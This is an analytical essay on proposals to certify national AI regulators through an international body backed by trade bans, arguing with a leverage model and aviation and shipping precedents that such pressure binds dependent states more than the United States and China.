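# Why certifying national AI regulators binds dependent states more than the United States and China

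## How certification of national AI regulators would work

Jurisdictional certification is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence across borders. An international body would examine how each state regulates AI, in law and in practice, and certify those that meet an agreed minimum. Certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified states. National regulators would still oversee companies, and the international body would not license companies or approve products.

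*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a report by twelve authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, gives the fullest version of the idea. It calls the certifying body the International AI Organization (IAIO), which does not exist. Earlier that summer, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) had suggested the central mechanism, which is that states might restrict AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they refuse flights from countries that fall short of aviation standards.

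The scheme relies on the threat of a trade ban. A state that buys its chips and models abroad has much to lose from one, but the United States and China may have little to lose because they host the most advanced developers and have very large home markets. If that is right, certification would slow the spread of dangerous AI to further countries but do little to change the most advanced development. Judging this objection requires a fairly exact description of the mechanism, because several of its details affect which states come under pressure.

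### From an agreed standard to a trade ban

Trager and colleagues model the IAIO on three existing bodies, the first two of which are United Nations agencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee aviation, and national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from states that fall short. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states' compliance with its shipping rules, and foreign ports can detain or turn away the ships of states that do not comply. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses states' measures against money laundering and terrorist financing, and puts weak performers on a "black" or "grey" list.

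For AI, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. States with advanced AI industries set up licensing and liability rules at home, and help other states to build matching agencies.
2. A group of aligned states founds the IAIO, which works out minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. The IAIO audits each state on two counts: whether its statutes contain the standards, and whether it can reliably enforce them.
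4. The IAIO certifies the states that pass.
5. Certified states apply the *import condition*: they admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain holds a certificate.
6. They may add the *export condition*: they withhold chips, models and other AI inputs from uncertified jurisdictions.

Some evidence supports the link to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects but that treaties with a trade component do much better.

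International inspectors would audit states rather than companies, because inspectors inside the leading laboratories would learn how those laboratories train their systems, and that knowledge could leak. If national agencies inspect the laboratories instead, each agency can keep its own country's secrets from foreign inspectors. Auditing states can also help regulators rely on their counterparts abroad, without whom they can hardly trace a global supply chain.

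The audit would cover results as well as statutes, probably on the model of FATF, which scores states against eleven "immediate outcomes". Many states would struggle with such an audit today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts nine dedicated AI regulators in the countries it covers, and five of them, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. None of the safety and evaluation institutes in the sample has such powers, though another ministry may hold them. For states that cannot build an agency, Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor firms directly at the government's request, while the government remains responsible for punishing them. They expect the United States and China to need no such help. Smaller states would therefore depend on the IAIO for regulation as well as certification.

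The import condition covers foreign chatbots and also goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions anywhere in their supply chains. A machine part might fall under it because an engineer had used a model from such a jurisdiction to design it. Customs officers cannot tell this by inspecting the part. Certified and uncertified planks also look alike, so the timber trade uses chain-of-custody audits that follow the wood from owner to owner. Techniques for marking digital files might make AI similarly traceable, but Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

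*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares this approach to the EU AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU's internal market. Both use market exclusion as the penalty, but the EU requires the system itself to comply, wherever its maker is based, whereas certification depends on the regulator in the maker's state. A perfectly safe system would therefore be excluded if it came from a state with a lax regulator.

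The export condition has more precedents. Groups of states already coordinate their exports of missile technology, nuclear goods and equipment for making chemical and biological weapons, and a "no undercut" policy keeps a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying but probably not sufficient, because exporting states also apply their own criteria, often geopolitical ones. This weakens the incentive to comply, since a state might rewrite its law, pass the audit and still not get the chips.

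Models are also harder to withhold selectively than chips. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026).

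### What a certified state would have to regulate

Trager and colleagues illustrate the standards with three kinds of licence, whose thresholds they offered in 2023 as examples only.

Anyone planning to train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) would need a licence for the model. Before training, the developer would describe the procedure, data and hardware to the national regulator, and the firm or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would have the technical means to check that the training ran on the declared machines. Firms that train at scale would need a separate licence, which would depend on their security, how they share models and their past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and their operators would have to account for the chips they buy, report customers who train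 frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed firms. National liability law would support these rules with damages and penalties.

These licences do not cap a model's capability. A demanding regulator could refuse permission often and a lenient one hardly ever, so the effect on the leading developers depends on how strict a minimum standard the states can agree on. Trager and colleagues mention a hard cap on training compute only as something national law might include, and note that a carefully designed cap would affect only the leading firms. Most states would therefore lose little from a cap, and the burden would fall on the United States and China.

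The thresholds would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same amount of computation. To revise them well, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best algorithms have become, but the firms and governments that know may decline to tell it. Under one remedy in the report, the IAIO would consider a standard that a state recommends without giving its technical reasons. The states with the most advanced algorithms would then have a large say in the standards other states must meet.

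### Making enforcement the default

States could apply the trade conditions in two forms, which Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, calls "basic" and "strong". In the basic form, each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong form, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, treat the import ban, and possibly the export ban, as another standard, so a state with lax trade rules would fail the audit just as a state with lax licensing would.

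The stronger form is meant to fix a common weakness of international agreements. If a state stops enforcing its AI rules, every other state would benefit from somebody punishing it, but the punishing state's firms would lose a customer, perhaps to a rival from a country that did nothing. Each government waits for the others, and often nobody acts, a problem economists call free riding. In the strong form, the trade ban is already in every member's law and takes effect when a state loses its certificate. A government that wants to keep trading with that state must either repeal its own law, which puts its own certificate at risk, or persuade the other members to change the common rule. Avoiding enforcement, rather than enforcing, then takes a collective effort. Trager and colleagues claim this reversal only "to some extent", and add that some parts of maritime regulation already work this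 way.

Certification binds a member only as strongly as that member wants to keep its certificate, and someone at the IAIO must still decide to withdraw the certificate if the member stops enforcing the rules. Withdrawing a small state's certificate would disrupt other members little, but withdrawing a very large state's would immediately cut every other member's firms off from its market.

Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade that reduces the strong form of the regime to the basic one or ends it altogether. In a hypothetical regime, ten members trade in AI, and one of them accounts for half of the trade. When it leaves, the other nine must by their own laws stop dealing with it. Each of the nine weighs the trade it has lost against what its certificate still secures, which is trade with the other eight. The members that sold mostly to the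 largest member leave first. Their exit makes the certificate worth less to those that remain, so the next most exposed member has more reason to leave. If one of the nine small members had left instead, very little would have happened.

### What the design takes for granted

The first step in the sequence depends on the leading AI states regulating AI at home. Trager and colleagues could reasonably expect this in 2023, when the United States, the EU and Britain were actively discussing AI rules and China had draft measures on generative AI. The United States has only partly met that expectation. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that government and industry might soon agree on a federal regulator for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers police their own industry. Its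 design was still undecided. That September six companies signed an accord at the White House on voluntary safety measures but left unclear how the measures would work in practice, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart (*Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra*, 2026). California has binding duties, but an IAIO auditor would still have trouble certifying the United States as a whole on this record.

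The scheme also needs members with large markets. Trager and colleagues say that certification would become extremely desirable if most large markets made their imports depend on it, though they think a few major players could make a start. Recent events offer some support for this hope, but more discouragement. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, backed a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The statement contains no trade penalty, binds no one and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, as Hindustan Times noted in *World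 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two months later President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News quoted him in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

A third, deliberate limit is that the regime would cover only civilian AI. It would exclude anything a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence use.

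### Whether trade law would allow it

Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the restrictions are, on their face, compatible with international trade law. The main agreements on goods and services let states restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Both also have a security exception that lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favours national rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

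A restriction may still have to pass a necessity test at the World Trade Organization. Panels weigh how important the protected interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The importance of public safety is easy to establish. Trager and colleagues admit that the measure's contribution and the availability of alternatives would depend on how states design the controls.

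An uncertified state challenging a ban would probably argue that importers should test its products instead of banning them by origin. The importers' best answer is that much of the danger lies in how a firm trains and guards a model, which border tests can't reveal. That answer holds only if the exceptions in trade law cover production methods as well as products, and Trager and colleagues say just that they "arguably" do. It is also debatable whether existing trade law applies to AI. Still, a lawful ban looks achievable, and politics is a more likely obstacle than law.

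### The argument that the pressure is uneven

Trager and colleagues maintain that all states would gain from the regime, including the technology leaders. Leaders would keep access to a world market with consistent rules, and their own agencies would protect their firms' secrets. Those firms would face fewer rivals with laxer rules and less risk of a backlash like those after Chernobyl and Fukushima, when an accident in one country changed attitudes to nuclear power in many others. Developing states would get pooled expertise, cheap monitoring and, if the IAIO or a sister body took on the task, a share of safe technology.

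For the leaders, most of these are reasons to want *other* states certified. The threat of exclusion from participating markets is supposed to bring a hesitant leader in and keep it in. Trager and colleagues say this threat gives all states an incentive to join and comply. But in their sequence the leading regulators start the regime, so it is much harder to see who could exclude them than whom they could exclude.

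Different writers have made parts of the resulting objection. Put together, it runs:

1. Certification has no force of its own. It moves a reluctant state only through *leverage*, meaning the expected loss that others can credibly impose on the state for refusing, compared with what compliance costs it.
2. Comparable regimes in aviation, shipping and finance have mainly moved states that needed access to larger markets, and have moved the states that own those markets much less.
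3. In AI, most states are *dependent*: they would lose much, and could replace little, if others cut them off from markets, models or chips. The United States and China would lose less or could replace more.
4. Compliance costs those two more than it costs anyone else, because a demanding standard would hold back their own leading developers while they compete with each other.
5. The most advanced AI development takes place in those two countries.

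The regime would limit which additional states and actors obtain advanced chips, models or the ability to train them (*diffusion control*), but it would not limit what the most advanced developers may train or use (*frontier restraint*).

Trager and colleagues come close to granting the first premise when they write that the incentive to conform comes from national interests and from the link between standards and trade. Harack counts it as an advantage that the regime needs no treaty, but this also means that a state unmoved by trade pressure would have no treaty obligation to comply. On the fourth premise, Hürriyet Daily News reports Trump's warning that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. A Carnegie Endowment working paper (2024) predicted that such strategic rivalry would constrain international AI institutions and noted that few experts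 had explored how.

The second and third premises are matters of fact, and the third may well hold for only one of the two countries, since one could depend on foreign chips far more than the other. The first premise covers only a reluctant power. A leading power that wanted the standard for its own safety could bind itself without being threatened. Even if all five premises hold for any single trading partner, many partners acting together might be able to impose a loss that the United States or China would notice.

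## Dependence and leverage

A state can trade heavily in AI and still depend very little on other states, because dependence means what it would lose and could not replace. Suppose one country buys $10 billion of foreign chips a year and could make 90 per cent of them at home, while another buys $2 billion and could replace none. If suppliers cut both off, the first would go short by $1 billion and the second by $2 billion, so the first is half as exposed despite buying five times as much.

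The idea goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a founding text of geoeconomics, which studies how states turn economic ties into power. Hirschman argued that because both sides gain from trade, either can hurt the other by stopping it. He called the resulting power the "influence effect". A country's influence over a trading partner grows with the partner's total gain from the trade, the length and pain of the adjustment if the trade stopped, and the strength of the groups in the partner country that depend on it. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Bulgaria sent more than half of its exports to Germany, but Bulgarian goods made up less than 2 per cent of German imports, so ending the trade would have done far more damage to Bulgaria's economy than to Germany's.

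*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes *sensitivity*, the harm a state suffers before it changes its policies, from *vulnerability*, the harm that remains after it has changed them. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil are about equally sensitive to a price shock, but a country that can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost is far less vulnerable than one that cannot. Dependence here means vulnerability, though sensitivity still matters to a government that cannot wait for a policy change to take effect.

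### A test of when the threat works

A simple inequality shows how dependence turns into leverage. It is an illustration, and all the figures put into it below are invented. A state complies with the certification standard when

q × V × (1 − s) > K

- q is the chance, as the state sees it, that others will really enforce the trade ban.
- V is the yearly value of the trade at stake, meaning both the markets that the import condition would close and the inputs that the export condition would withhold.
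- s is the share of that trade the state could replace, at home or from countries outside the regime.
- K is the yearly compliance cost, including any strategic advantage the state gives up.

The left side is the expected loss from refusing. The table shows the test for a small importer and a leading AI power, with amounts in billions of dollars a year.

| Case | q | V | s | Expected loss | K | Result |
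|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer, demanding standard | 0.9 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.2 | Complies |
| Leading power, demanding standard | 0.2 | 150 | 0.6 | 12 | 200 | Refuses |
| The same, with enforcement likely | 0.9 | 150 | 0.6 | 54 | 200 | Refuses |
| Leading power, reporting duty only | 0.2 | 150 | 0.6 | 12 | 20 | Refuses |
| The same, with enforcement likely | 0.9 | 150 | 0.6 | 54 | 20 | Complies |

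The leading power always stands to lose more money than the small importer, even when it thinks enforcement is unlikely. It refuses the demanding standard because compliance costs it a thousand times as much as it costs the importer. The importer has no frontier developers to restrict, so it pays only for a regulator and some paperwork.

If K were 200, even certain enforcement would not make the leading power comply, because its expected loss would be only 60. If it could replace none of the lost trade, the loss would be 150, still less than K. The small importer, by contrast, complies if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above about 7 per cent.

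These results depend on the figures, and using market value for V is especially doubtful because losing an essential input can cost a state far more than the input's price. If each dollar of lost trade also reduced output by a dollar, and the leading power could replace only a tenth of what it lost, its expected loss at q = 0.9 would be 243, and it would comply even with the demanding standard. A real chokepoint could therefore make a leading power comply, if other states controlled it and were prepared to use it.

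### Why others may not enforce

The table gives the leading power a low q because punishing it would hurt the states that do so. Their firms would lose models and services they use daily, and the leading power might retaliate, possibly outside AI.

A mid-sized state would enforce if it valued enforcement at $1 billion a year in added safety and expected it to cost local firms $0.5 billion. But a 50 per cent chance of retaliation costing $4 billion would raise the expected cost to $2.5 billion, and the state would look for a way to avoid enforcing. The leading power can work this out too, so it would lower its estimate of q without having retaliated against anyone.

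The strong form of certification should raise q by making enforcement the default. But a government facing a $2.5 billion loss has a strong incentive to argue within the IAIO that the leading power should keep its certificate.

The size of a country's economy is an imperfect guide to its ability to retaliate. Ernest Liu and David Yang, economists at Princeton and Harvard, built a framework from Hirschman's predictions to measure how much political pressure a country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their measure covers trade in general, so it applies only loosely to AI. If it does apply, states would hesitate more to enforce a ban against China than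 against the United States, and the two countries should have different values of q.

### How long the threat lasts

The difference between sensitivity and vulnerability matters most when a state can replace lost trade, but only slowly. Suppose a standard costs the leading power $100 billion a year and q is 0.9. Before the leading power replaces any of the trade, its expected loss is $135 billion a year. Once it has replaced 60 per cent, the expected loss falls to $54 billion a year.

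If replacement takes one year, only a government that plans no more than a year ahead complies. Over two years, a government would lose 189 by refusing and 200 by complying. If replacement takes five years, any government planning up to eight years ahead loses less by complying. Chip factories take years to build, so the five-year case may fit hardware better than models, which a well-equipped rival can train in months.

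The threat also gives its target a reason to escape it. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own early argument for stopping at the asymmetry. He thought that a dependent country usually pays closer attention to the relationship than the dominant one does, and works harder to get free of it. In the terms of the test, s rises over time, and it may rise fastest in the states threatened most openly. A certification regime that used a chokepoint against a leading power would probably speed up that power's search for a substitute.

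### The cost depends on what the standard demands

The last two rows of the table change only the standard, keeping the same state and trade as the two rows before them. The leading power loses 20 instead of 200 by complying with a duty to report large training runs or account for chips, so it now complies if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in three. Whether certification binds the leaders therefore depends on what the standard requires as well as on who is asked to meet it.

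The political scientist Daniel Drezner found a similar pattern in other industries. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that the great powers, which he then counted as the United States and the European Union, write the world's regulations because their internal markets are so large. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he called agreement among the great powers a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance of any cross-border issue. Whether they agree depends largely on adjustment costs, meaning the domestic burden each would bear in changing its existing rules. He argues that globalization makes coordination more rewarding for large economies but hardly reduces those costs.

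His internet case is close to a natural experiment on K. Where the United States and the EU saw large benefits and low adjustment costs, they coordinated effectively, even though they left the management to private bodies. Where internet rules touched on privacy or free speech, adjustment costs rose sharply and governments defended their own standards, some by heavily restricting internet use. Market sizes were the same in both situations, so they can't explain the difference.

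Genetically modified crops are a case where both the United States and the EU would have found it hard to change their rules. They adopted different rules, and each promoted its own in friendly international bodies. Neither changed the other's preferences, even though the United States dominated production of the crops and the EU kept tightening its standards. Other countries split between the two sets of rules. This is good evidence that one large market often cannot get another to change its rules, at least where farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups are entrenched.

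AI fits the theory less well. Drezner expected coordination to be hardest in mature or immobile sectors, because people who cannot easily leave an industry put more effort into politics. Frontier AI is young and its regulators have few established rules to replace, so by his reasoning the adjustment costs should be moderate. They are high because of the fear of falling behind a rival, which has little role in a theory based on crops, medicines and financial codes. That fear also makes K unstable, because much of the strategic cost would disappear if the United States believed that China would accept the same limit and keep to it.

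The reasoning becomes circular if, whenever a great power refuses a standard, an observer says that its adjustment costs must have been too high, because then no refusal could count against the theory. The inequality has the same weakness unless somebody estimates K before the state decides. That is feasible for a reporting duty, where K consists mainly of staff, audits and some loss of secrecy. For a cap on training compute, the estimate depends on how much a government thinks a lead in AI is worth, and valuations by officials in the same government may differ by a factor of ten.

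Designers of the regime might try to bring the leaders in with a reporting duty, which costs little, and tighten the standard later. The test suggests this would work only up to a point, because a member that leaves escapes the whole cost of compliance, not just the latest addition. In the example above, the standard could tighten only until it cost 54. Membership might raise that ceiling a little if firms came to rely more on certified partners. Negotiators can also make the opposite mistake and weaken a standard until everyone can sign it. Governments around the Mediterranean reached consensus on an anti-pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

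### What studies of treaties show

Trager and colleagues base part of their case for trade penalties on a large review of the evidence on treaties, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The review gathered quantitative studies of what treaties among more than two countries achieved. The researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounted for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 such studies. Of these, 82 reported their results fully enough to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis. The combined studies covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

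The team put the outcomes on a common statistical scale and compared six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. In those five fields, enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to improve results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

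Hoffman's team found that treaties about trade and finance work, and that enforcement may help treaties about other things. The second result is encouraging for certification, since an audit with no penalty attached would belong to the group that does not seem to work. But Trager and colleagues go too far when they cite the study as evidence that agreements whose enforcement provisions are linked to trade and finance law are the most likely to succeed. Poirier told Nautilus that in trade and finance it made no difference whether a treaty had an enforcement mechanism, and the results for other treaties do not distinguish trade penalties from other sanctions.

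The difference matters because trade treaties mostly commit states to things they expect to profit from, whereas the IAIO would threaten states with a loss of trade to get safer AI. The most similar treaties in the study are environmental or security treaties with penalties, for which the evidence is positive but weaker. The comparison is even looser because the IAIO might not be based on a treaty.

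The study also provides little evidence about powerful states. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists planned comparisons by policy field, enforcement mechanism, type of outcome, number of parties and study design. None of these separates strong states from weak ones. A treaty that changed the conduct of 150 small members but not the two largest could still show a substantial average effect. This is the pattern to expect if the objection to certification is right, so the headline result is compatible with the objection being right or wrong.

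In an earlier review of 90 evaluations, *Assessing the expected impact of global health treaties*, Hoffman and Røttingen (2015) concluded that treaties succeed in shaping economic matters but fail to achieve social progress. They suggested three reasons, one of which is that economic treaties give those with power an incentive to act. This explanation fits the leverage argument well, but they inferred it from the contrast between fields and did not test it on powerful and weak states separately.

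Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to have larger effects, which bears on how to approach the leaders. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that provisions weaken as more governments have to agree on them, though small groups may simply contain states that already agree. Either way, the result gives some reason to doubt that a demanding standard would survive negotiation among nearly 200 states.

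### Where the test is too simple

The inequality assumes that a state can only comply or refuse, but a leading power can also set up its own regime. The United States and the EU created a private body, ICANN, to manage the internet when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, looked like an obstacle to their plans for it. After developing countries won more freedom in 2001 to override drug patents for public health, the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms. Drezner concludes from such cases that smaller states can change how governance is attempted but not how it turns out. If the United States were unwilling to seek certification, it could offer its allies a laxer certificate along with access to American models. Every state that accepted would raise s for the United States and lower q for the original regime.

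The calculation also leaves out reputation. A government may dislike being listed among countries with unsafe AI even if it loses no trade. If avoiding that embarrassment were worth $10 billion a year to the leading power, it would accept the reporting duty even at q = 0.2, because $12 billion plus $10 billion exceeds $20 billion. For it to accept the demanding standard at q = 0.9, reputation would have to be worth more than $146 billion a year, which is hard to believe.

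The treaty research gives mixed support to the idea that reputation influences governments. The measured effects were largest around the time of signing, before the legal procedures had started, which suggests that the attention and contact involved in a negotiation influence governments. But transparency procedures alone did not help. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments wanted the diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences afterwards. Reputation can also discourage compliance, because a president who has promised never to yield to foreign regulators loses political support by yielding, and that loss adds to K.

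The most serious simplification is treating national gains and losses as if one person bore them all, which governments do not do. Hirschman recognised this when he included the groups that live off the trade among the sources of influence. Exporters who would lose foreign customers may lobby for certification, and a government may give their losses extra weight. If the leading power's government counted those losses double, it would accept the reporting duty at q = 0.2, because the loss of 12 would count as 24. To accept the demanding standard, it would have to weight exporters' losses nearly four times as heavily as the cost of compliance at q = 0.9, and about seventeen times as heavily at q = 0.2.

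Trager and colleagues note that when the EU passed its data protection regulation in 2016, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep their access to the European market. They could do this without Washington passing a matching law. Under jurisdictional certification, firms cannot comply on their own, because the certificate belongs to the state. An American company shut out of certified markets can move abroad, give up those markets or put pressure on its own government, so exporters have a stronger reason to lobby than they would under a product standard.

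Which firms would lobby, and for what, is less clear. A frontier developer with many foreign customers would lose sales under the ban and freedom under the standard, and might well lobby against both. Manufacturers that use AI but do not build it would be more reliable allies of certification, because they too would lose exports under the import condition, but a limit on frontier training would do them little harm. Widening the ban to cover more of these manufacturers' goods would enlarge that lobby, but certified states would also have to refuse many more products that their people want to buy. If doubling V to 300 halved q to 0.1, the leading power's expected loss would still be 12.

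## Certification in aviation and shipping

The leverage test has so far used invented figures, but aviation and shipping, two of the models Trager and colleagues chose for the IAIO, offer real cases. In both industries, the states that control the airports and ports decide for themselves when to punish a poor regulator.

### From a poor audit to frozen routes

ICAO began auditing states' safety oversight in 1999. Its auditors check eight "critical elements", including aviation law, inspector training, airline surveillance and the correction of known faults. Shortfalls are normal, and in both 2014 and 2024 the average score for each element was between 48.5 and 78.3 per cent (ICAO, 2025). ICAO leaves its members to decide which shortfalls justify keeping a country's airlines out.

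In the United States, the FAA decides whether a foreign country oversees its airlines adequately, through an assessment programme that dates from 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency judges the country's oversight, not the individual airlines, against ICAO's eight elements. Countries that meet the standards are rated Category 1, and the rest Category 2. The FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or "codeshare", which means that an American airline sells seats on their flights under its own name. A bad ICAO audit does not by itself trigger a downgrade, but an FAA policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) lists adverse ICAO findings among several warning signs that could prompt the agency to reassess a country.

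The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a set of proposed changes, describes the steps from finding to penalty. Inspectors brief the foreign authority, give it written findings and hold a final discussion at least 15 days later. If the faults remain, the country drops to Category 2. Its airlines may normally keep their existing US flights but cannot add any, and American airlines must end their codeshares with them. The FAA's 2022 policy statement would have frozen a country's flights at existing levels earlier, as soon as the agency notified it of a reassessment. The FAA suspended that policy in 2024, after what it called inquiries and questions, and proposed putting an asterisk beside the country's rating instead.

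The FAA rates only foreign regulators. ICAO audits the United States like any other member, but a poor result would carry no penalty for American airlines unless another country acted on it. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh and a group of small eastern Caribbean islands among the countries in Category 2 in April 2025, and China in Category 1. So aviation does have a system that certifies jurisdictions and attaches a trade penalty, but a country with a very large market issues the certificate.

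### What a downgrade does

Mexico is a good test because its airlines depend heavily on American routes. The FAA put the country in Category 2 on 25 May 2021, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), and the rating lasted until 14 September 2023. Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) reports that Mexican airlines held about 32 per cent of the market between the two countries before the downgrade and 27 per cent in the first half of 2023. A freeze can produce such a fall without removing any flights. If Mexican airlines had carried the same traffic throughout, growth of about 19 per cent in the whole market would have reduced their share by this much.

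The head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Skift (2023) that national airlines had lost more than a billion dollars. Courthouse News quoted a critic, Rodríguez, who estimated the loss of market share at roughly half and suspected that the FAA's technical grounds hid economic motives. Both had reasons to stress the damage, and Argus' figure seems safer. But the suspicion about motives has some basis, because American airlines could still fly to Mexico, and foreign carriers were free to expand while their Mexican competitors could not. Apart from the lost codeshares, the United States came close to profiting from enforcement.

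This makes the FAA's threat very believable, but it also makes the case a poor guide to AI, where a ban would hurt the enforcing states' own firms.

Mexico complied. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) credits more than two years of joint work, including repeated visits by American safety experts. The improvement may not last, because the FAA had already downgraded Mexico around 2010, when the country recovered in only about four months, a specialist told the American business aviation association, NBAA (2021).

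Lost trade explains Malaysia's response less well. The FAA reassessed Malaysia in April 2019 and put it in Category 2, although Malaysian airlines flew very little to the United States. Malaysia still worked to regain Category 1, and in ICAO's *The Restoration of Malaysia’s Air Safety Rating to Category 1* (2022) its officials presented the recovery to other governments in the region. Hopes of future routes may have motivated Malaysia, but concern for its reputation probably did too. When the FAA (2022) downgraded Russia in April 2022, no scheduled flights linked Russia and the United States, so a ban on new ones did not reduce existing service.

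### Whether oversight improves

The FAA claims broad success. Its first assessments found two-thirds of foreign authorities deficient, and by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The two figures cover different groups of countries, because since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries from the list after four years without US flights, codeshares or much contact with the agency.

Suppose the FAA assesses 30 countries and finds 20 deficient. Eight of the 20 repair their oversight, ten give up on the American market and leave the list, and two remain in Category 2. The list now shows 18 of 20 countries, or 90 per cent, in Category 1, although fewer than half of the deficient authorities improved. The real share that improved may well be higher than in this example, but it cannot be worked out from the FAA's percentages.

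In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) found a relationship between states' compliance with ICAO standards and fatality rates. National income and population were also associated with fatalities. This is some evidence that the standards matter for safety, but it is little evidence about the effect of downgrades. Testing that effect would require following countries before and after a downgrade and comparing them with similar countries that the FAA did not downgrade. Mexico and Malaysia are decent evidence that a downgrade can get a government to repair its oversight, at least for a while. It is plausible but unproven that downgrades generally have this effect.

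### How ports police other countries' ships

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a state that is responsible for its safety and pollution standards. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has conducted compulsory audits of these flag states since 2016, but the audits carry no penalty. Penalties come instead from port states, whose inspectors may board a foreign ship and detain it until the owner repairs serious faults.

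European coastal states and Canada pool their ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. They sort flags into white, grey and black lists according to how often inspectors have detained their ships over three years. Inspectors visit ships under badly rated flags more often, and all members refuse entry to such a ship after repeated detentions. A well-kept ship under a poor flag can still trade, so this penalty is milder than the one planned for AI, which would shut out even good products if their regulator was bad. It still hurts the flag state, which loses fees if shipowners move to another register.

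States with large registers and small home markets, such as Liberia and Panama, are the most exposed to this pressure. The United States is less exposed because fewer than 200 large ocean-going merchant ships fly its flag, while much of the world's fleet needs its ports. As in aviation, it inspects others far more than they inspect it.

Port states also apply MARPOL, the IMO's main pollution treaty, to ships from countries that never joined it. The treaty requires that these ships get "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member countries. A state therefore cannot protect its shipping from an IMO rule just by rejecting it. The import condition would have a very similar effect for AI.

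Both systems fit the second premise of the objection because they put the most pressure on states that need access to another country's market. Foreign regulators have tried to bind the United States, China or both on three occasions, which help show whether the pressure can also work in the other direction.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The country where an aircraft is designed normally certifies it, and other countries' regulators largely rely on that certificate. Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The day after the second crash, China ordered its airlines, which operated about a quarter of the 737 MAXs in service, to stop flying them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told other regulators the same day that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Australia, Britain, the European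 Union and others suspended it within another day, and Canada followed on 13 March. The FAA grounded it later that day, citing wreckage from the crash site and new satellite data.

Foreign regulators also kept control over the plane's return. The EU's aviation agency insisted on reviewing the design and approving Boeing's changes rather than delegating the work to the FAA. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and the EU two months later. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the plane only in January 2023. In January 2020, before any of these approvals, Boeing put its costs at more than $18 billion.

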